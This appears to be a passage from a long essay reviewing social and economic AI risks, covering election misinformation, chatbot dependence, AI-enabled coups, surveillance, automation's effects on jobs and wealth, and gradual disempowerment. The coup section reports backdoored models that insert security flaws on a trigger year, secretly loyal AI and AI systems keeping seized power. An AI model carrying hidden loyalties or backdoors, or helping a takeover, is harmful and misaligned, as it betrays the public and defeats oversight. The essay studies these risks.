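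Something like this has already happened by accident or mischief. In May 2025 the AI company xAI said that an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok's instructions had made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude. A slight bias in answers about taxes or immigration would be much harder to notice.

### False stories in the 2026 midterms

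Polluting shared information takes several steps. Someone produces false or worthless material at almost no cost and puts it where people or search tools will find it. A news outlet or chatbot then repeats it, which makes it seem authoritative. Some readers believe it, and others become so wary that they stop believing accurate reports too.

The campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections provided examples of the early steps. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (The Standard, 2026) reports that researchers had identified 220 AI-generated political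 advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle.

Chatbots also repeated false stories. In late October, a video that was probably AI-generated accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that a chatbot can make such a story more credible than any social media post. After fact-checkers debunked the video, the news agency AFP tested the tools and found that they cited the fact-checkers. The danger is therefore greatest in the first hours or days after a story appears, and just before a vote, that period may be all that matters.

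Ordinary chatbot errors may affect more people than foreign propaganda. According to Arab News, the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40% of chatbots' answers about the election. Google's Gemini gave a deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania that was a week too late, so anyone who relied on it could have lost their vote. But Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center found that chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, although most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video.

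These findings measure attempts, errors and spending, not how many people changed their vote. Campaigns might be spending more on AI-generated advertisements only because AI is a cheaper way to make advertisements they would have made anyway.

The evidence on loss of trust is better. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones, and on average got 28% of the answers right. Others took a quiz on where real pictures had been taken. Readers who took the AI quiz were much more worried about misinformation than the others and trusted every news source slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and about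 a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later.

So fakes can make a reliable source more valuable even as people trust it less. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to a good newspaper, and the quiz had no detectable effect on how often light readers visited. People who don't read a newspaper may react differently when they learn that they can't tell a real picture from a fake.

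### People who rely on chatbots

In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of emotional dependence, assigning 981 people to use a text or voice chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

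A smaller trial did include such a group. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. The result is reassuring about light use, but it provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for four hours every night, and researchers can't easily assign people to do that for a year.

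Heavy emotional use seems rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that was still about 1.2 million people.

Practical dependence is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the harm depends on how people use the tool.

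Dependence could also make persuasion easier. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. The experiments so far have mostly tested a single conversation between strangers, so they don't measure the effect a year of daily advice could have.

### Earlier alarms about new media

Experience with earlier technologies is a good reason for scepticism. In 1938 newspapers reported that the radio play *The War of the Worlds* had caused mass panic across the United States, but historians have found little evidence that it did. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's role in the 2024 elections, describes current fears about AI as part of the same cycle of alarm. It argues that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more in those elections than AI did.

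The review also cites unusually strong evidence that voters are hard to move. A combined analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, however much AI they use.

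The comparison with advertising is imperfect because an advertisement can't answer questions. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. But a conversation can only persuade people who take part in it, and few people want to argue about politics with a machine for 15 minutes.

A better reply is that propaganda can do more when only one side can broadcast. In democracies, opposing campaigns mostly cancel each other out, and *Don't Panic Yet* limits its argument to broadly democratic systems. Adena and colleagues found that radio reduced support for the Nazis while Weimar governments controlled it, then increased that support after Hitler became chancellor and took over broadcasting. On this evidence, AI persuasion would be most dangerous once someone already controlled what the main chatbots tell people.

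### Why rulers need soldiers and officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could help a handful of people take over a country, even an established democracy. They point out that every ruler needs soldiers to use force and officials to carry out policies, and both can refuse. If AI systems could do this work and reliably obeyed one person, those refusals would no longer matter.

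History mostly supports the claim that refusal matters. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal is not always enough. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government removed him and found other commanders. Refusal also often fails to prevent coups. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Rich, established democracies have had hardly any successful coups, so they have the most to lose if AI weakens this protection.

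The next premise is that AI could replace the people who refuse. The argument, published by the institute Forethought, concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Public evidence doesn't show that current systems surpass them in all those areas. How much AI would have to do depends on the route to power. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes a coup that uses the existing armed forces, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and an elected leader who gradually dismantles the checks on the office.

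A private robot army is the least plausible of these today, because people still have to build, arm, fuel and repair the machines, and any of them could refuse or warn others. An elected leader needs much less, since an AI system might take an afternoon to draft an unlawful order or search millions of records for critics if civil servants refuse. AI's rapid progress on the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index suggests that it will be able to replace office workers long before soldiers, so the leader would still need police willing to use force, for example to arrest a judge.

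The systems would also have to obey the plotters. According to Davidson and colleagues, leaders could openly have AI systems built to be loyal to them, or someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people trust. Experiments show that hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

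Auditors can sometimes find hidden objectives in a model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered one that the researchers had trained into a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. If a company's leaders had a hidden objective put into a model, they could deny outside auditors that access.

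The last part of the argument is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Companies already restrict some models for good reasons, as OpenAI does with its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6. These restrictions create a conflict between preventing biological harm and preventing political harm, because keeping a dangerous ability away from terrorists also leaves fewer people able to use it against an attempted takeover. Davidson and colleagues favour sharing the most advanced systems among several institutions, which might reduce the conflict without removing it.

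Plotters would also take a large risk themselves, because the AI systems that seized power for them might keep it. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust these systems with the seizure of power and couldn't easily use humans to keep them in check. That risk could deter a careful plotter, but it would not help the public if a reckless one went ahead.

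### Surveillance with fewer informers

Keeping a ruler in power takes less capable AI than putting one there. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for a population of 16 million, but they couldn't listen to everybody. If 50 million people each send 20 messages a day, and an officer can read 2,000 a day, reading them all would take 500,000 officers. An AI system could scan all the messages and pass a few hundred to a small office.

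There is some evidence that this kind of technology works. Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is sceptical about persuasion but expects monitoring to be one of the areas where AI changes politics most, especially for governments and groups that previously lacked the staff for it. It also warns that states that control AI development could build their preferred version of events into the technology.

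Surveillance also weakens the protection that comes from people refusing orders. A colonel who doubts an order usually wants to know whether other colonels will refuse too, and asking them is dangerous if AI reads every message. But a government that knows who opposes it still needs people or machines to act on that knowledge. The Stasi's files did not prevent East Germany's collapse. When about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces did not open fire.

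### Which mechanism could be catastrophic alone

A successful AI-enabled coup would immediately reach the severe level on Saeri and colleagues' scale, one level below catastrophic. Persuasion alone probably wouldn't, because someone who wins an election dishonestly still faces the courts, the army and another election. Polluted information mainly makes other disasters worse, such as when people in an epidemic believe false advice about treatment.

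Dependence could do enormous damage if it affected enough people. If it took away 2% of the value of each year of life for 100 million people over 40 years, the loss would equal 80 million years of life, about the same as in the hypothetical epidemic that killed 2 million. For the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate, the same calculation gives about 1 million years. To match the epidemic, dependence would have to become far more common or far more harmful than current evidence suggests.

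A coup would count as a catastrophic lock-in only if the new regime lasted. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies without a secure successor, the elite splits, the population revolts or another country intervenes. Loyal AI systems and total surveillance would make splits and revolts less likely, but the ruler would still die and other countries could still intervene. A takeover of one country is therefore more plausible than a permanent takeover, unless that country's AI is so far ahead that no other country can resist it.

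## Economic harm: jobs, wages and the ownership of wealth

Employers depend on staff who can refuse to work, much as rulers depend on soldiers and officials. If AI did the work instead, the staff would lose their bargaining power. How bad this would be depends on whether people lose their work for a few months or for good, and on who receives the income they used to earn.

### Four outcomes that people often merge

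People often use "mass unemployment" to refer to several different outcomes, some much more severe than others. The table shows what each would mean for a translator who earns $40,000 a year.

| Outcome | What happens to the translator | Statistic that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary unemployment | She loses her job in March and finds another at the same pay in October | Unemployment rate |
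| Permanent fall in wages | She finds work but never again earns more than $20,000 | Wages after inflation |
| Wider wealth gap with everyone richer | She earns $50,000, while the owners of AI companies become a hundred times richer | Shares of wealth |
| Absolute poverty or dependence | No work pays enough to live on, so she relies on benefits or relatives | Poverty rate, share of income from benefits |

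Unemployment could stay at 4% while wages halved, as long as people took whatever pay was on offer. Total output could grow in all four cases, so national income is a poor guide to any of them. If the translator lives in Manila and the owners live in California, inequality between countries rises, but neither country's own inequality figures will show it.

### How automation changes the demand for work

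The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described the main forces through which automation affects employment in "Automation and New Tasks" (2019). A job consists of many tasks, and automation displaces people from some of them. It also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Over time people also invent new tasks, which is how an economy that once employed mostly farmers came to employ web designers.

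Suppose a translation agency handles 100 documents a month at ten hours each, or 1,000 hours of work, and AI cuts the time to two hours per document. If lower prices triple the orders, the agency needs only 600 hours and dismisses two fifths of its translators. If orders rise sixfold, it needs 1,200 hours and hires more. Translators fare worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it takes over their tasks without lowering prices enough to attract new customers.

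The same balance determines the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. The labour share can fall while wages rise if output grows faster than pay.

Job gains may also take longer to appear than job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues this from American data for 1978 to 1998, a period of rapid computerisation. The data separate jobs at existing firms from jobs at firms that entered later. Each group of new firms kept about 80% of the jobs it began with, so employment accumulated as more groups entered. If AI follows this pattern, the first few years of figures would make its effect on jobs look worse than it turns out to be. But the pattern depends on people getting the new tasks, and AI that learns quickly enough might do those too.

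### Fewer jobs for the young, and the argument over why

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms until June 2026. The study ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

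Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an assistant. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, so there is no sign yet of economy-wide job losses.

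*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. When staff work from home, beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so employers prefer experienced people. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, and the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. The paper uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken alone, either AI exposure or remote work predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires for a difference of two standard deviations between occupations. When the analysis includes both, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect shrinks sharply, often to a level that chance could explain.

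The timing supports them. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper based on employers' records, describes an immediate drop in hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds after the release, and a 12% fall in their employment over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Yet only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, as Employ America, a policy research group, points out. Some firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but AI is unlikely to have been doing the work already.

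Remote work appears to explain a small part of the gap, though. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers shrank only from 18% to 15%. Accounting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees made much more difference. With education, remote work and interest rates all included, the gap was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, but it could also be how AI harms young workers, since AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

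Against the remote-work explanation, they argue that the losses are greatest where people use AI to automate tasks and that they shrink with age, which would not be expected if remote work were the cause. The gap also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is a less likely cause. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, don't rule out strong effects of AI. Remote work and AI may also be connected causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that working from home broke junior jobs into routine written tasks that a machine could later take over.

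Unemployment has changed less than the ADP figures might suggest. According to OPB, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed in June 2026, compared with 4.1% of all workers. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined a government household survey for June to August 2026. They think 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate but didn't change that result. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by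 0.85 points for the least exposed.

These findings are compatible with a 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse is counted in the payroll data as a warehouse worker instead of a programmer, but she isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by only about 2%. If AI is responsible, the harm so far is more likely to be worse careers than long unemployment.

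### Forecasts that differ by a factor of ten

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. Economists at Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would add 7% to world output over a similar period. The disagreement is mostly about the share of tasks. If AI took over 40% of tasks at Acemoglu's cost saving, the gain would be nearly 6%. AI's progress on freelance jobs since 2024 suggests that 4.6% is too low, although much of the economy is physical work that no language model can do.

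Two other researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, concluded in 2023 that economic growth ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, though they weren't confident of it.

Forecasts of output don't show who would receive it, and explicit probabilities for wages are rare. In a podcast summarised by Empiricrafting, the hosts discussed a paper by Restrepo on wages in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. One host gave a 71% chance that wages will buy more a century after AGI arrives than they do today, while the other wouldn't commit himself.

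### The cost of computing as a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can in principle do every kind of work and that computing capacity keeps growing. Each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing to reproduce. Competition then limits a worker's wage to

wage ≤ value of one unit of computing × units needed to reproduce the worker's hardest task.

Suppose an accountant can check invoices, audit accounts or negotiate with clients, and AI needs 1, 10 or 40 units of computing, respectively, to reproduce an hour of this work. If a unit costs 50 cents, no employer will pay her more than 50 cents an hour to check invoices, $5 to audit or $20 to negotiate, so she does best to negotiate all day. Before AI could negotiate, she might have earned $35 an hour because the skill was scarce. Once it can, her pay drops to $20 if she has nothing harder to switch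 to. If programmers then reduce the computing needed for negotiation to 10 units, her pay drops to $5.

Restrepo expects both the price of computing and the amount needed for each task to settle above zero. Wages therefore stay positive but stop growing with the economy. If all workers together are worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900 units, workers' total pay is the same but makes up only 1% of income. AI computing capacity is still far from that level. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's total in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second. At Restrepo's lowest figure for a human brain, 10^15, the combined capacity of all living people's brains is about 800 times that total.

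Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work such as producing food and energy, without which the economy can't keep growing, from "supplementary" work such as live performance, hospitality and the arts. In this scenario, AI eventually does some of every bottleneck task, but people may keep much of the supplementary work. Their pay still can't rise above the cost of the computing that could do the same job, because an employer would replace a musician who charged more than that.

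Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a representative 1% of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before AGI, they would produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they earned in the economy with AI, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses all its resources as well as it can.

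The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Real workers in such a zone would also need land and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo concedes the point, but thinks AI would help expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though that gain could go to landowners rather than to workers who rent. The result also covers only the total, so the accountant can lose her $15 an hour while somebody else gains more.

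*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes another assumption by allowing that moving around and handling objects, which people find easy, may take far more computing than mathematics. If automating essential physical tasks takes enough computing, people keep doing them and the labour share stays above zero for a long time, or for ever if computing stops growing. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines eventually do all of them. Until then, the range of possible wages widens as automation spreads, so pay in the early years could be unusually high or low.

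How suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and software is the limit, firms adopt each new AI ability as soon as it works. Some workers then lose much of their income at once, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large temporary wage premiums.

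### When the labour share falls from 60% to 30%

Income that workers lose goes to the small group of people who own capital. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults own 76% of the world's wealth and the poorest half own 2%. The table describes a hypothetical country with an output of 100, where the richest tenth own 80% of the capital and earn a quarter of all wages.

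| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 30%, same output | Labour share 30%, output tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Income of the richest tenth | 47 | 63.5 | 190.5 |
| Income of everyone else | 53 | 36.5 | 109.5 |
| Average income of the richest tenth, as a multiple of everyone else's | 8.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

If output doesn't change, the other nine tenths lose 31% of their income. Output has to grow by 45% to restore their income, and it has to double to restore the income of people with no capital. If output triples, the nine tenths more than double their income and the richest tenth quadruple theirs. So the same fall in the labour share can lower most people's incomes, or raise everyone's while widening the gap, depending on how much AI adds to output.

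### Whether ownership would concentrate without limit

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and get higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital needed labour. When owners accumulated more hammers than there were workers to use them, hammers lost value and wages rose, which limited inequality. Machines that can use the hammers themselves would remove this limit.

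Small differences in how fast fortunes grow would then compound. If one family's fortune grows by 5% a year and another's by 2%, the ratio of the first to the second grows 18-fold in a century and 330-fold in two. Today a poor family can narrow such a gap through a well-paid career, but it could hardly do so if wages were a tiny part of all income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

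Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the essay conflates several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether some investors really get better returns than others. For example, if a data centre costs $100 million, earns $25 million a year and lasts five years, its owner has to set aside $20 million a year to replace it and can keep only $5 million. Capital's share of income before replacement costs can therefore approach 100% while owners have much less than that share to spend or reinvest.

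The claim that concentration has no limit depends more on the question about returns. In a world without wages, if every family saved the same fraction of its income and earned the same return, inequality would stay at its existing level, however high. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell argues that a growing share of returns already goes to private investors, out of ordinary savers' reach. He also expects inheritance to matter far more once nobody can get rich by working. But heirs squander fortunes, divide them among children and lose them in wars, and Trammell and Patel accept that such shocks have reset inequality before. Extreme inequality seems likely if the labour share falls close to zero and nobody intervenes. It is much less certain that inequality would then grow without limit, because the same families would have to keep saving more or investing better for centuries.

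### Countries that own little of the computing

Many poor countries have grown by offering cheap labour to foreign companies, first in clothing factories and later in call centres. Trammell's interview also discusses how this catch-up growth could end if machines do the work at the same cost anywhere, because companies would then have little reason to open factories or offices where wages are low. The income would go instead to the countries that own the machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* notes that American and private owners dominate the world's AI computing.

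Rich countries may still feel the first job losses. Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work. Poor countries could also gain much as consumers, for example through cheap medical advice where there are no doctors. Their greatest danger is losing the route by which South Korea and China became richer. Their governments would also find it hard to tax owners who live abroad.

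### How losing a job can shorten a life

Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter measured the effect of job loss on mortality in "Job Displacement and Mortality" (2009). They matched earnings records from Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s with later death records. To avoid counting men who lost their jobs because they were already ill, they studied long-serving men whose employers had laid off much of the workforce. In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later the rate was still 10% to 15% higher. A man who lost his job at 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less.

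At that rate, between 54 and 81 million such job losses, or between a third and a half of the American workforce, would destroy as many years of life as the hypothetical epidemic that killed 2 million people. Job losses on that scale would be far beyond anything in the current data.

The Pennsylvania figures may not apply directly to AI. The men had held steady jobs in a declining industrial region, and many Americans lose their health insurance with their job. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen also found higher mortality after plant closures in Denmark, where health care is free, so insurance can't be the whole explanation. A bigger difference is that AI so far seems to reduce hiring, and people who aren't hired have no long-held job to lose. Their health may still suffer. Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter found that Americans who started work during the recession of the early 1980s had higher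 death rates from their late thirties onwards, including from drug overdoses and liver disease.

Across the whole population, though, death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. Christopher Ruhm showed in 2000 that American mortality falls by about 0.5% for each percentage point increase in unemployment. People drive less in a recession, and factories pollute less, which can prevent more deaths than job losses cause. Unemployment caused by AI might not bring that benefit, because output and traffic would keep growing while people lost their jobs. Nobody has observed this combination on a large scale, so its death toll is very uncertain.

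### When a wealth gap is itself a catastrophe

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, not whether others have more. On his view, the outcome in the last column of the table is not a catastrophe if everyone's share of the 109.5 is enough for a good life. Derek Parfit raised a problem for the view that a gap is bad in itself. That view implies that destroying the owners' fortunes would be an improvement in at least one respect, because it would close the gap, even if nobody else gained anything.

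Still, the translator can become worse off in some ways even as her income grows. City land and places at the best schools are in limited supply, so how much of them she can get depends on her income relative to other people's. If everyone in the hypothetical country spends the same fraction of their income on land, the share of land that goes to the poorer nine tenths falls from 53% to 36.5%, even though their incomes have doubled.

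Dependence is more serious. Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that the purpose of equality is to end relationships in which some people are at the mercy of others. People who live on an allowance from the owners of machines, or from a government those owners influence, may eat well and still have no say in whether the allowance continues. Restrepo writes of people in such a world that "we would not be missed", so a strike would give them no leverage.

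A wealth gap is a catastrophe in its own right when it leaves very large numbers of people in lasting poverty, or dependent on payments that others can stop at will. An income-weighted measure of welfare would reflect the poverty, but not the dependence as long as the payments continued. When a wealth gap does neither, extreme wealth matters mainly because it can cause other harms, especially when its owners use it to capture a government.

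## Sudden catastrophe and slow erosion

An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people within months, while a small group of owners might need decades to turn its wealth into control of a government. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses this difference in speed to distinguish decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken a society's ability to cope until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

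Kasirzadeh's decisive risks come from a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, so epidemics don't strictly fit the category. Most epidemics would also leave survivors who could rebuild. An epidemic is still the clearest example of a sudden event, while most social and economic harm builds up gradually. But biological, social and economic harms can each be sudden or gradual.

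| Kind of harm | Sudden form | Slow form |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | A contagious pathogen spreads around the world | Better advice and cheaper equipment raise the chance of an attack a little each year |
| Social | A small group seizes power with AI's help | Surveillance spreads and people stop trusting accurate reports |
| Economic | Many firms adopt a new AI ability at once and dismiss staff | Wages stagnate and a few families come to own most of the machines |

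Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with an imagined world of 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and faked material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Earlier disinformation keeps people from cooperating. A world with more trust and working governments might have recovered from the same blackout within weeks.

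The last step in this story is the weakest, because past civilisations have collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, which is why COVID-19 soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But world output also recovered, passing its 2019 level in 2021. To the objection that nobody can predict how so many small harms will combine, she answers that this is a reason to monitor them for early warning signs. That is sensible, but she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them almost any series of bad events would fit the hypothesis.

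### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. Nobody has to plot it, and every AI system may do what its owner asks. Their argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour, thought and consent.
2. AI can replace people in all three.
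3. The pressure to serve people then weakens.
4. No other force restores it.
5. The loss of human influence could become permanent.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the problem potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more. Labour receives about 60% of American national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so companies have to attract both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and let them vote. Ideas depend on people too, because a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a sceptical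 response, accepts that culture is limited in this way and agrees that cultural change would be more frightening without that limit.

Rentier states, whose governments live on oil or other resource income and so need less from their citizens, provide some evidence. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil has paid for free health care and many public-sector jobs, but citizens mostly lack a say in how the country is run. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better than poverty would. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is wrong about both countries when it claims that most people there and in Venezuela live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

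Norway is the best counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian, though others dispute their result. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but mostly don't work or fight. So governments may keep serving people they don't need if those people already have political power. But most adult Norwegians still work, pensioners have children who do, and no country has ever been in the position of needing hardly any of its people.

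AI could replace workers because an employer can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing. Expectations could speed up the change, since people who expect AI to take over a profession have little reason to train for it. There may already be a small example in culture. In 2023 a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the character seems to have spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

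AI may replace human workers far from completely, especially in physical work or where a law requires a human judge. The remaining need for human workers would protect some people better than others. A government that still needed a tenth of its citizens as soldiers, nurses and engineers would have to keep that tenth content, but not necessarily everyone else.

### Votes and shares

People the economy no longer needs could still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will continue to elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Taxing the work of AI systems to fund this might do less damage than taxing wages, because people may work less when their pay is taxed more, while an AI system may have no clear sense of leisure to choose over work.

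Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections can survive while their results matter less. Politicians may rely on AI to tell them what to legislate, how to word it and what existing law means. Redistribution also gives a government that supports its citizens out of AI profits leverage over them, whereas a government that lives on their taxes needs their cooperation. This explains why a government might want to ignore voters, but not how it could do so. If elections are fair, a party that promises higher payments can win. Somebody would then have to stop the winners from governing, which is closer to a coup than to gradual drift.

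People could also keep control by owning the machines. Shareholders don't need a job to have a say in a company, and AI advisers could help them exercise it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that legal ownership would be enough. In an interview with Wiblin, he imagines a small group of humans who own an economy perhaps thousands of times the size of today's but produce nothing and don't make the decisions. He compares them to a monarch who owns everything in theory but has become a figurehead. He adds that humans might still keep their property, since supporting them would be very cheap.

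The English landed aristocracy, an example in *Gradual Disempowerment* that comes from Beren Millidge, illustrates quiet decline better than monarchs do. The aristocracy entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful, then lost power to entrepreneurs. Among monarchs, Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and James II fled abroad.

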